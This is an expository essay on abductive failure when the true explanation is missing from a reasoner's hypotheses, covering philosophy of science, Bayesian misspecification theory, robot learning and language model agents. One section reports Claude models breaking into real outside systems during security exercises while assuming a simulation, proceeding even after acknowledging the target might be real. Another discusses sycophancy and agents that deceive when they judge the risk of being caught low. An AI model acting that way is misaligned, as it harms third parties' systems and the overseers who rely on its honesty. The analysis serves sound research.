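# Missing Hypotheses and Abductive Failure in Language Model Agents

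## What does it mean for the true explanation to be missing?

Abduction is inference from observations to an explanation, as when a doctor sees a rash and concludes that the patient has measles. The observations never guarantee the conclusion. A reasoner can go wrong by weighing them badly, or can weigh them well and still be wrong because the true explanation never came to mind. Philosophers and statisticians studied this second kind of error long before people used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to look for the causes of illnesses and software failures.

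In an invented example, a web service slows down every day at noon. Pages that normally load in 0.2 seconds take two seconds, and load times return to normal by 12:30. The engineer on duty writes down three possible causes: more people use the service at lunchtime, a scheduled report locks the database, or a cache (a store of ready-made answers) expires at noon and the service has to rebuild it. The engineer has not thought of the actual cause, which is another team's backup that starts at noon and overloads a disk the two teams share.

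The three causes on the list make up the engineer's hypothesis space, the set of explanations a reasoner can consider. The backup is a missing hypothesis, a true explanation outside that set. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. The probabilities of the three causes must still add up to one, so evidence against two of them raises the probability of the third, even if it is a poor explanation.

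*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, defines abduction as a process with two stages. In generation, the reasoner produces candidate explanations, and in selection, the reasoner compares them and picks one. The survey was needed partly because researchers had used "abduction" for either stage. Some asked models to choose between given explanations, while others asked for an explanation from scratch. The engineer may have made no mistake in the selection stage. If visitor numbers rise by a tenth at noon and there is no trace of the other two causes in the logs, lunchtime traffic is the best of the three explanations.

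An obvious repair is to add "something else" to the list. This catch-all hypothesis holds that none of the three listed causes is the true one (¬H1 ∧ ¬H2 ∧ ¬H3), so with it on the list, one entry must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) explains why this helps less than it seems to. "Something else" makes no definite prediction about what will happen next Sunday at noon, so it will rank low as an explanation, if anyone can rank it at all. The backup would have ranked first if the engineer had thought of it. A catch-all can remind the engineer to keep looking, but it doesn't indicate where to look.

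### Four ways for an investigation to fail

An engineer who ends the week with the wrong answer may have reached it in any of four ways, and would have needed different help in each case.

There may have been too little evidence to identify the true cause. If the engineer has only a graph of response times, a noon backup and a noon database report predict the same curve. The sign of this failure is that a competent judge, given the same evidence and a complete list of possible causes, still cannot choose between them. A new measurement, such as disk activity on each machine, distinguishes the two causes.

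Now suppose the disk graph is already on the screen, with a spike at noon that comes from outside the service. The engineer looks at it and can't think of an explanation. A colleague asks whether somebody might be running a backup, and the engineer sees at once that this fits. The hypothesis was missing, because the notes never mention a backup and naming it was enough, without any new measurement. The test has to keep the evidence fixed because new evidence, such as a list of running programs that includes "backup", often suggests the explanation and supports it at the same time.

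In a case of wrong selection, the engineer's notes list the backup as a possible cause and the available evidence favours it, but the engineer blames traffic anyway, perhaps because traffic caused last month's trouble. A colleague who mentions the backup tells the engineer nothing new. A failure is one of wrong selection if the engineer had listed the true cause but reached a conclusion that the evidence did not support at the time.

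A failure to revise an explanation can be detected only if the notes are dated. On Monday, traffic is a reasonable guess for why the service is slow. On Tuesday, the engineer doubles the number of servers and the slowdown stays the same. On Sunday, hardly anyone visits, yet the service slows down at exactly noon. An engineer who still blames traffic a week later has kept an explanation after the evidence turned against it. One way to check is to give the whole record to a colleague who has not yet formed a view. If the colleague rejects traffic and the engineer does not, the difference comes from the engineer's earlier commitment, since both have seen the same facts.

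The failures also combine. An engineer may keep blaming traffic only because no better explanation has come to mind, and this missing hypothesis looks like stubbornness until somebody suggests the backup as the cause. The final wrong answer is not enough to tell the four failures apart. Distinguishing them requires the notes, the order in which they were written, and ideally a chance to change one thing.

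### Peirce, van Fraassen and Stanford

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American philosopher who coined the term "abduction", used it mainly for the first of the two stages. He called it "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*). His *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* (1903) gives the form of the inference. Someone observes a surprising fact C. If A were true, C would be "a matter of course". So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

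The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that this inference cannot be the source of the new idea, since A already appears in the second premise. Peirce himself had written that nobody can conjecture A "until its entire content is already present in the premiss". The engineer can apply the schema to the idea of a backup only after thinking of it.

Later formal work has mostly not explained how hypotheses arise. *Abductive Computational Systems* (Sood, Grace and colleagues, 2025) reviews several formal accounts and finds that a leading modern successor to Peirce's schema does not explain it either. The paper also describes abductive logic programming, a family of programs that do produce explanations mechanically, by working backwards from an observation to causes that a programmer has declared possible in advance. These programs do well at diagnosis in closed, well-defined domains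 but struggle in open ones, as one would expect when a programmer has to write down the hypothesis space.

Peirce assumed that people have an instinct for the truth that lets them guess the right explanation in a finite number of tries. Bas van Fraassen attacked a similar assumption in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), where he criticized the textbook rule that one should accept as true whichever candidate best explains the evidence. Comparing the candidates only with one another doesn't show that any of them is true. The rule is reliable only if the best explanation overall is usually among those somebody has thought of, and van Fraassen saw no reason to assume that it is. If it is missing, the chosen explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot".

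A standard reply, from Peter Lipton and Alan Musgrave, is to infer the best explanation only if it is also good enough. Under this rule, the engineer would have left the verdict open, because a 10% increase in visitors is a poor explanation of a tenfold slowdown, even if it is the best one on the list. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has yet supplied a criterion for "good enough". The rule also doesn't prevent someone from inferring a false explanation that is good enough.

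Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) is about false explanations of that kind. Van Fraassen had argued that a better explanation might always lie outside the list, and Stanford used the historical record to argue that one often has. He held that scientists repeatedly accepted the best theory they had while failing to conceive of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about as well and that later scientists came to accept. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. In astronomy, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each proposed an unseen planet to explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, and observers found Neptune. Le Verrier proposed another planet when Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, but that planet did not exist. Physicists now explain Mercury's orbit with general relativity, which did not exist until 1915.

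Stanford's critics commonly reply that past failures are weak evidence of present ones, because far more scientists now search far more widely than in Darwin's day. Stanford has answered that peer review and competition for grants push modern scientists towards safe ideas. Neither side has directly measured how many alternatives go unconceived, which is hard to do because the alternatives are unknown.

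Many people could have told the engineer about shared disks, whereas nobody in 1859 could have told the physicists about general relativity. Most of the failures that researchers study in language models are like the engineer's, in that somebody knows the explanation, and very often the model does too.

### What an agent can consider

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability that depends on all the text before it. A language model agent is a language model inside a scaffold, a program that supplies tools, memory and a loop of actions. The model writes its reasoning and then a command, such as one to open a log file. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent investigating the noon slowdown might repeat this loop hundreds of times before it reports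 a cause.

The agent has no list of hypotheses unless someone asks for one. Its hypothesis space is implicit and consists of the explanations the model is likely to write, given the text so far. "Likely" is a matter of degree. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of mentioning a backup each time it proposes a cause. If the attempts were independent, it would have about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of never mentioning a backup in twenty attempts. In a real run, the attempts are not independent, because the model continues from its earlier reasoning. Pages of reasoning about the database tend to make another thought about the database more likely.

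An explanation can be missing from an agent's investigation even if the model can describe it when asked. For example, a model that never raises the possibility of a backup on a shared disk while investigating a slow web service may, when asked directly whether such a backup could slow the service, describe the mechanism correctly and suggest how to check for it. For an agent, "missing" therefore has to mean missing from a particular run, or from a stated number of runs under a given prompt.

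### Simulated or real: the Claude incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) gives an unusually detailed record of AI agents holding on to a false explanation. It covers four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The two main explanations for what they saw were an elaborate simulation and the real internet.

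Claude Mythos 5 did consider the true explanation, that it was acting on a real system. It noted in its reasoning that the bot protection on a sign-up page seemed like the real internet, but one action later it had again settled on a simulation. Anthropic found only three such moments, about 1% of the model's actions. In 72% of the actions, the reasoning treated the output as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address the question. The researchers then showed each piece of output, without its history, to separate instances of the same model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system.

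That fairly well rules out the possibility that the model had too little evidence, and it suggests that the model chose the wrong explanation and then failed to revise it. The comparison is slightly flawed, because the separate instances were not told that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. Another of Anthropic's experiments avoids this problem. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. About 180 actions later, about 15% did, and later still almost none did, even though signs of a real network kept appearing. A reasonable starting assumption cannot explain why the model's belief moved away from the evidence.

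It is less certain whether this was a belief at all. When the researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the share of reasoning in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% at one decision point, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet reliably turned it away from that route. The four failures describe the explanation an agent writes down, and here that explanation may have had little effect on what the agent did.

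In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model debated at length whether the system was real or simulated. It counted 31% of the evidence it discussed as signs of a real system, while a separate instance shown the same pieces one by one counted 66%. The model concluded that the system was simulated, and reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. It had considered both explanations and chosen the wrong one, so the true explanation was not missing in this case. It eventually changed its conclusion when it recognised the name of a real company.

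Claude Opus 4.7 is the closest case to a missing hypothesis. It accepted that the company it had found was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It rarely considered that the company might be unrelated to the exercise or that nobody had given permission. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model questioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in 1.5% of runs. When given "a real company, unrelated" as one of three possible answers, it assigned that answer an average probability of 25%, so naming the true explanation was not enough for the model to favour it. But when the researchers asked exactly who had granted permission, and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it had no such permission.

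## What does a Bayesian reasoner conclude when none of its hypotheses is true?

The engineer who crosses out two of three causes and grows surer of the third has made no mistake in arithmetic. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, requires it. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if H is true. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior. P(E) is the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over every hypothesis on the list, so it has no term for a missing hypothesis. Dividing by P(E) makes the posteriors of the listed hypotheses add up to one.

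When we use Bayes' rule to compare two hypotheses, P(E) cancels, and the odds between them change by the ratio of their likelihoods. If the evidence had one chance in a million under the first hypothesis and one in a billion under the second, the odds shift toward the first by a factor of a thousand. We can't tell from the odds whether both hypotheses are terrible.

### The closest false hypothesis wins

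Statisticians measure how far a hypothesis is from the truth with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the world produces each observation x with probability P(x) and the hypothesis gives it probability Q(x), the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to a hypothesis is the average of log(p/q) over the observations the world produces, where p is an observation's true probability and q is its probability under the hypothesis. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

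*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) describes where the posterior concentrates when no hypothesis is true. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017) gives the result in its simplest form. If exactly one hypothesis has the smallest divergence from the truth, the posterior concentrates on that hypothesis as independent observations accumulate. This follows from the law of large numbers, because each observation changes the log-odds between two hypotheses by an amount that averages to the difference between their divergences. Given enough observations, even a very small difference makes the reasoner nearly certain of the hypothesis with the smallest divergence.

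*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models that no finite list of numbers can describe, such as the set of all smooth curves. Its two main conditions are that the prior puts enough probability near the closest hypothesis and that the set of hypotheses is not too complex. The condition on the prior is not enough by itself. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) constructed examples in which the prior favours the neighbourhood of the closest hypothesis but the posterior fails to settle there.

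Under both theorems, the closest hypothesis can still be far from the truth. Even a hypothesis with a low divergence can have the wrong mechanism, because the divergence only compares predictions. For example, the engineer's hypothesis about the database report has a divergence of nearly zero on a graph of response times, but rescheduling the report would not fix anything.

### A coin with the wrong two hypotheses

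Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, 50% and 80%, starting with even odds between them. The divergence of the 50% hypothesis is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020 nats a toss. For 80% it is about 0.105. The log-odds in favour of 50% therefore grow by about 0.085 a toss on average. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the reasoner favours 50% by e^8.45, or roughly 4,700 to 1. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, the odds are about 5 × 10^36 to 1, so the reasoner is almost certain of the false 50% hypothesis even though it has updated correctly on every toss.

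Berk warned that the posterior may not converge when two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth. For example, suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner allows only a 40% or 60% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds for 60% by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails there have been. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads or tails is ordinary, and it corresponds to odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1. The reasoner is nearly always sure of one of the two wrong answers, and it will keep switching between them for as long as the tossing continues.

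Suppose the reasoner in the 60% coin example also has a catch-all hypothesis, that the coin has some other bias, with every bias from 0% to 100% equally likely. Unlike the engineer's "something else", this catch-all makes definite predictions. It gives every possible number of heads in 100 tosses the same probability, 1/101, or 0.99%. The 50% hypothesis gives exactly 60 heads a probability of 1.08%, so after 100 tosses the two are about tied. The catch-all does no better because it puts most of its probability on results far from 60, such as 3 heads or 97. With 180 heads in 300 tosses, it leads by about 30 to 1, and with 600 in 1,000, by more than 20 million to one. By then, nearly all of its probability lies on biases close to 60%.

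More data cured the misspecification only because the catch-all contained a hypothesis that fit the data. A machine that prints heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, over and over, also gives 60% heads. The catch-all will learn the 60% to any number of decimal places, but after a million tosses it will still give heads about a 60% chance on every toss, whatever came just before. The reasoner lacks a hypothesis with a different structure, meaning the form of a model rather than the values of its coefficients, because every hypothesis in the catch-all has the same structure and differs only in one coefficient.

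### When the best available hypothesis loses

In Berk's result, the reasoner ends up with the best of the hypotheses it has. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that this can fail to happen even in a textbook problem, fitting a curve to points.

The points come from a simulation that tosses a fair coin for each one. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1 and y is noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The right curve is the flat line y = 0, which the model contains. But the model wrongly assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere, when half of the points have no noise.

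Given 100 such points and a choice of polynomials up to degree 50, ordinary Bayesian inference produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly. In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, which used many independent input variables instead of polynomials, the results got worse with more data, and the posterior moved to increasingly complex models. The points at zero caused the problem, even though they lie exactly on the correct line. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed them, ordinary Bayesian inference did very well.

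This happens because a Bayesian reasoner predicts with a weighted mixture of its hypotheses, and a mixture can make predictions that none of its members can. Averaging curves that agree at zero and disagree elsewhere gives confident predictions at zero and vague ones elsewhere, which imitates the uneven noise that the model rules out. The mixture of bad curves then gives the data a higher probability than the single best curve does. Bayes' rule favors whatever gave the data a higher probability, so someone who wants to know the curve gets the wrong one. The theorems of Kleijn and van der Vaart remain true, but this problem doesn't meet their conditions.

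The repair is to make the reasoner learn more slowly. In generalised Bayes, the likelihood carries an exponent η, the learning rate:

P(H | E) is proportional to P(E | H)^η × P(H).

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes, and with η = 0 the reasoner never learns anything. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses η by going through the data in order and measuring how well individual hypotheses drawn from the posterior at each stage predict the next point. A posterior spread over individually bad curves does poorly on this test, so SafeBayes lowers η. In the polynomial example it chose about 0.4 and recovered a nearly flat line. The obvious alternative is to treat η as another unknown and apply Bayes' rule to it, but this did not lower η nearly enough.

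A low learning rate would help less in the coin example. With η = 0.4, the odds for 50% over 80% after 100 tosses are about 29 to 1 instead of 4,700 to 1, which is a more sensible level of confidence. But after 1,000 tosses they are about 5 × 10^14 to 1. The reasoner still reaches the same false answer, only more slowly, because 60% is not one of its hypotheses. SafeBayes helps when the model contains a good hypothesis but the posterior fails to concentrate on it. Grünwald and van Ommen built their data to show what can go wrong, not how often it does, and they say that real data need further study.

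### Checking the winner

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses with one another but doesn't test whether the best of them fits the data. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that good statisticians check this anyway, and that such checks fall outside the theory that all learning from evidence is Bayesian updating. On their account, a statistician uses Bayes' rule to fit a model, works out its implications, tries to refute it, and changes it when it fails. They complain that the purely Bayesian view has encouraged researchers to compare models without checking any of them, and that some theorists have discouraged checking because it has no place in their framework.

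One common check is to simulate new data from the fitted model and see whether the real data would stand out among them. The reasoner who is certain of the 50% coin can simulate many sets of 1,000 tosses. A set with 600 or more heads turns up about once in seven billion. So something is wrong with the model, and the reasoner has found this out without a better hypothesis to compare it with. The same check is weak after only 100 tosses, since a fair coin gives 60 or more heads about 3% of the time.

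A check can only fail on the feature someone chose to examine. Once the reasoner has settled on 60%, the machine with the repeating pattern passes any check on the number of heads. It fails a check on runs because it never prints three heads in a row, while 1,000 tosses of a real 60% coin usually contain a run of ten or more. But anyone who thinks to check runs already partly suspects that the tosses depend on one another. A failed check also doesn't supply a replacement hypothesis. Gelman acknowledges that the philosophy is underdeveloped, according to a contribution to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019).

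Putting a "none of these" catch-all on every list would keep everything inside Bayes' rule, but its likelihood is an average of the likelihoods of all the unlisted hypotheses, weighted by their priors, and nobody can compute that average without listing them. The coin's catch-all avoided this problem only because every alternative was a number between 0 and 1. The unlisted explanations for the noon slowdown have no such range. Even for the coin, somebody had to choose how to spread belief over those numbers, and the choice affects the result. If belief within the catch-all is spread evenly over biases from 50% to 70% instead of over all of them, then 60 heads in 100 tosses favour it over the 50% hypothesis by a little more than four to one, where before there was a tie.

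### When the reasoner's actions choose the data

The reasoner's beliefs don't affect how the coin lands, but an agent's beliefs affect its actions, which affect what it sees. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) extends Berk's result to this case. The title combines Berk's name with that of John Nash, whose equilibrium is a situation in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

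A Berk–Nash equilibrium consists of a way of acting and a belief that support each other. For a single agent, it has to meet two conditions:

- The way of acting is the best one, given the belief.
- The belief gives all its probability to the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, where the average runs over the observations that this way of acting produces.

A Berk-Nash equilibrium reduces to an ordinary Nash equilibrium if the agent's hypotheses include the truth and its data single out one prediction for every action. Otherwise, the agent can hold a false belief indefinitely. Esponda and Pouzo proved that every game in their framework has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, and that if the behaviour of agents who update by Bayes' rule settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

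Their example of an instructor, which goes back to Tversky and Kahneman, shows how a false belief maintains itself. A student performs twice, and the instructor praises or criticises the first performance. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, and the instructor's comments have no effect. But the instructor believes that the second performance equals the first, plus an effect of the praise or criticism, plus noise. This model excludes regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

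Suppose the instructor starts by praising every above-average performance and criticising every below-average one. Praised students do worse next time, by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and criticised students do better by the same amount. The best-fitting hypothesis available to the instructor is that criticism helps and praise harms. The instructor therefore begins to criticise performances that were slightly above average, limited only by a penalty for giving undeserved verdicts. If that penalty is twice the performance's distance above the mean, the equilibrium is to criticise every performance less than about 0.88 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly four students in five. Students then improve by an average of 0.33 standard deviations after criticism and decline by 1.43 after praise. The instructor attributes these changes to the verdicts and so keeps the same policy.

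The instructor has enough evidence, because the instructor tries both actions forever and sees the result each time. But the instructor's model lacks one coefficient, a number that multiplies the first performance. If the model included it, the instructor would learn that the coefficient is zero and that praise and criticism have no effect.

Behaviour may also fail to settle. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. The better price is 2, at which the seller sells 34 units on average, compared with only 2 units at 10. The seller knows that demand falls in a straight line but doesn't allow for a line as steep as the true one. Sales at 2 fit a line that predicts 10 units at the higher price, for an income of 100 instead of 68, so the seller has reason to raise the price. Sales at 10 fit lines on which the lower price looks better. Each price therefore produces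 evidence for switching to the other, and in the only equilibrium the seller mixes the two. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, start from the fact that such learners' actions do not always converge.

### "Epistemic Traps": does this describe language models?

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) applies this theory to language models. Its main case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In the paper's mathematical model, an agent can either agree with the user or correct them. Agreeing wins approval with probability pS, and correcting wins approval with probability pH. The agent can only entertain hypotheses in which the two probabilities add up to one, so any evidence that raises its estimate of pS lowers its estimate of pH.

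Suppose agreement wins approval 60% of the time and honesty 90%, but the agent's model assumes that the two probabilities sum to 100%. An agent that always agrees observes the 60%, infers that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing, so it never discovers the 90%. An agent that starts out honest observes the 90%, infers 10% for agreement, and stays honest. Both outcomes are Berk–Nash equilibria, and an agent that agrees more than 80% of the time ends up always agreeing. When both probabilities are below 50%, each action looks worse than the other as soon as the agent tries it, so the agent alternates between them. Honesty is the only lasting outcome when its approval probability is above 50% and that of agreement is below 50%. For an agent with a correct model, it would be enough for honesty to have the higher probability. Xu and colleagues get the same result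 for hallucination by replacing agreement with "fluent but false".

A second theorem concerns an agent that risks getting caught when it deceives. The agent's hypotheses are an interval of possible risks. If the whole interval lies below the risk at which deception stops being worthwhile, the agent deceives forever, however often it is caught. If the whole interval lies above that threshold, the agent never deceives, even when the actual risk is zero.

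These proofs hold for an agent with a given hypothesis space, but the experiments do little to settle whether a language model has that space. Xu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In the sycophancy experiment, a model chose 50 times between agreeing with a false statement and correcting it, and received a score of 0 or 1 after each choice. The prompt contained the last ten choices and scores, which stood in for the agent's beliefs. The results resembled the theory's predictions. Models were reliably honest when only honesty was rewarded, varied a great deal from run to run when both actions were rewarded, and switched often when neither was.

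But a reasoner with an adequate model of approval could behave like this if it remembered only the last ten rounds and rarely tried alternatives. Once its last ten choices are all agreement, it has no record of what honesty earns. It then fails because it has too little evidence, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from a missing hypothesis. A simple rule of repeating an action that just earned a point and switching after a zero would also produce stable behavior where rewards are high and switching where they are low. Showing misspecification would require giving the model ample evidence that both actions usually win approval and finding that it still could not learn this. A current model would probably learn it.

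In the deception experiment, the researchers wrote the hypothesis space into the prompt. They told the "overconfident" agent that its risk of getting caught was below 10% and that it would "rarely update this belief, even after failures". It kept deceiving almost every time, even when it was certain to be caught. They told the "pessimistic" agent that the risk was above 90%, and it almost never deceived. This shows that the models followed their instructions despite contrary evidence, but not that models have such limits without those instructions.

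The theory also assumes an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and acts on the result. Training with human feedback adjusts a model's weights to earn more approval, but it doesn't require the model to have a belief about how approval works. So the theorems are best read as a warning about what would happen to an agent whose hypotheses were too narrow in this way. As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose building agents that cannot represent the beliefs that would justify unsafe acts, which amounts to choosing a safer misspecification. Their pessimistic agent, for example, stays honest because it cannot learn the truth about a harmless environment.

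### Learning little from what no hypothesis explains

A reasoner may notice that it is missing a hypothesis even when it cannot say what that hypothesis is. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built this ability into a robot arm that learns what people want when they guide or push it.

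The robot carries a cup from a shelf to a table. It assumes that the person cares about some weighted combination of features it knows, such as smooth movement, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. Each hypothesis θ is a set of weights and gives every movement a cost, C. The robot expects people to choose low-cost movements, though not perfectly:

P(movement | θ, β) is proportional to e^(−β C).

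With β = 0 the person moves at random, and the larger β is, the more closely the person follows θ. Designers usually fix β in advance. A robot with a fixed β has to treat every push as evidence about which hypothesis is right, because it cannot conclude that none is. Bobu and colleagues let the robot estimate β together with θ. The estimated β is high for a hypothesis that explains the movement well, so if it is low for all of them, the robot has grounds to think that its features leave something out.

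They illustrated this with three demonstrations. From a computer-generated path that kept the cup as close to the table as possible, the robot inferred the right weights with the highest β. From a person's shakier version of the same path, it also inferred the right weights, but with a lower β and a less concentrated posterior. The third path, also computer-generated, was perfect for keeping the cup away from the person's body, but the robot had no feature for this. Its posterior spread almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β, so it interpreted the path as random movement.

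The robot has to respond at once to corrections during a task, so it needs a faster way to estimate β. It calculates how much the push changed the features it knows, and then the smallest push that would have made the same change. The more force the person used beyond that minimum, the lower the estimate of β. Pushing a mug straight down is an efficient way to lower it. A person who tilts the arm to keep the mug upright may also lower it a little by accident, but much of their force doesn't affect its height, so the robot estimates a lower β.

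The robot then weighs two possibilities: that its features explain the push, and that they do not. For the second it needs the likelihood of a catch-all, and Bobu and colleagues supply one. If the push was about something else, its effects on the known features should scatter at random around the values in the robot's current plan. The resulting rule is

new weights = old weights − α × p × (change in features),

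where α sets the size of a step and p is the robot's probability that its features explain the push. With p = 1 this is the usual learning rule, and with p = 0 the robot learns nothing from the push. A robot with the usual rule took the attempts to keep the mug upright as instructions about the distance to the table, and its arm began to swing up and down. The robot that estimated β mostly ignored them and moved smoothly. Depending on the task, a robot with low confidence could also stop and ask what the person meant.

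This catch-all has a usable likelihood because the setting is small. The robot has a model of what an irrelevant push should look like, and the researchers could measure how β behaves with and without the relevant feature because they had told people what to correct. Nobody can give an engineer a similar description of what an unknown cause looks like on a graph.

The method also does not give the robot the missing feature. A robot that ignores attempts to keep the mug upright avoids learning something false about the table, but it still tips the mug. Bobu and colleagues also point out that a large hypothesis space will nearly always contain something that explains a single push fairly well, so the robot will mistake a missing hypothesis for a little noise. This limitation matters more as models get richer. The problem can be detected only from many different corrections, when some hypothesis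 explains each correction but no single hypothesis explains them all.

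## When is it worth searching for a new kind of explanation?

The robot arm in the last section could detect that a push was probably unrelated to its existing features, but it had no way to decide whether to look for a new one. Looking takes time. For example, the engineer could spend two days listing every job that any team runs on the shared hardware to find the cause of the noon slowdown. That is probably worth doing if the service will run for years, but not if the company will shut it down on Friday, even though the evidence is the same in both cases.

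Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, turned this choice into a small problem that a computer can solve almost exactly, and then gave the problem to language models. A learner predicts a series of labels. Its loss on each label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that label, so a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 nats and a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. The learner starts with one family of rules and can accept a penalty to use a richer family as well, which Li and colleagues call expansion. The richer family is already built, so the problem isolates the decision to look and leaves out the hardest part of the engineer's task, which is inventing that family.

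### Surprise, evidence and value

A surprising failed prediction is not always a reason to search for a new kind of explanation. Surprise is −ln q, where q is the probability the learner gave to the label it then saw. A single misprinted label can make this value large even when the learner's rules are right.

Structural evidence is evidence that the whole family of rules is inadequate. Li and colleagues measure it by comparing the best single rule in the current family with a catch-all predictor, which assumes no rule and only counts which labels have appeared at each input. The structural evidence is the logarithm of the probability the catch-all assigned to all the labels so far, minus the logarithm of the probability the best rule assigned to them. If the current family contains the true rule, the chance that this number ever reaches ln(1/α) is at most α. A learner with a threshold of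 3 nats, which is about ln 20, therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If no rule in the family is true, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of labels, at a rate equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the closest rule. The same quantity determines which false hypothesis the posterior concentrates on in Berk's theorem.

The value of expansion is the learner's expected future score if it expands now, minus both the penalty for expanding and the expected score from the best alternative. It depends on the evidence, the size of the penalty, and how many predictions are left.

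In one version of the problem, Li and colleagues compared three histories whose deviations from the current rule added up to the same total. In the first, one label was far off and the deviation did not recur. Although this was the most surprising label in any of the three histories, the best response was to ignore it, whatever the penalty for expanding the set of hypotheses. In the second, the deviation recurred at a single input, and the best response was to remember that input as an exception. In the third, the deviations fell on inputs that shared a property, and this was the only history in which it was best to expand the set.

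### How sure does the learner have to be?

Suppose the learner must either expand now or never expand. Let p be its probability that it needs the richer family, H the number of predictions left, and c the price. If the learner does need the richer family, staying with the old one costs it Δ per prediction. If it doesn't, expanding costs it δ per prediction, because a predictor that takes more rules seriously gives less probability to the right one. For each remaining prediction, expansion gains Δ with probability p and loses δ with probability 1 − p. It is worth the price when

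H{pΔ − (1 − p)δ} > c.

Solving for p gives the belief the learner needs:

p > (c/H + δ) / (Δ + δ).

Suppose Δ = 0.8, δ = 0.05 and c = 4. With 30 predictions left, c/H is 0.133, and the learner should expand once p exceeds 0.183/0.85, or about 22%. With 10 left, the threshold rises to about 53%. With 5 left, expanding never produces a net gain, because even if the richer family is certainly needed (p = 1), the improvement is only 5 × 0.8 = 4, which equals c.

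The level of evidence at which a learner should start looking therefore depends on the case. A learner that always expands at 50% waits too long in the first case and acts slightly too early in the second. Li and colleagues point out that several existing systems that add hypotheses use a fixed threshold on some measure of fit. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) describes a related trade-off for language model agents, where each exploratory action reduces the reward for eventual success, but there the agent is uncertain about variables that somebody has listed in advance.

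### Sixteen positions and four causes of failure

The one-step rule leaves out two alternatives a sensible investigator might choose: making an easy local repair or waiting for one more observation. Li and colleagues added both in their Structural Revision Environment.

The inputs are 16 positions in a row, and each has the label 0 or 1. The current family contains threshold rules, under which every position from some point upwards has label 1. The richer family adds interval rules, under which only the positions between a lower and an upper end have label 1. An interval looks just like a threshold until the learner sees positions above the upper end. Each observed label also has an 8% chance of being flipped. A full episode has 40 observations, and odd labels in it can come from any of four sources:

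- Noise (40% of episodes): a threshold rule is right, and every odd label is a random flip.
- Exceptions (20%): a threshold rule is right except at one or two positions, where the label is always reversed.
- Drift (15%): the threshold moves once during the episode.
- A new rule (25%): the true rule is an interval, so no threshold is right.

Li and colleagues never told the learner which source it faced. To compare the four sources fairly, they used the same sequence of positions and the same random flips for each.

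The learner can keep its current predictor without penalty, patch one position by keeping a separate record of the labels seen there, expand, or wait for the label of a position announced in advance and then choose. The standard penalties are 0.5 for patching, 4 for expanding and 0.1 for waiting.

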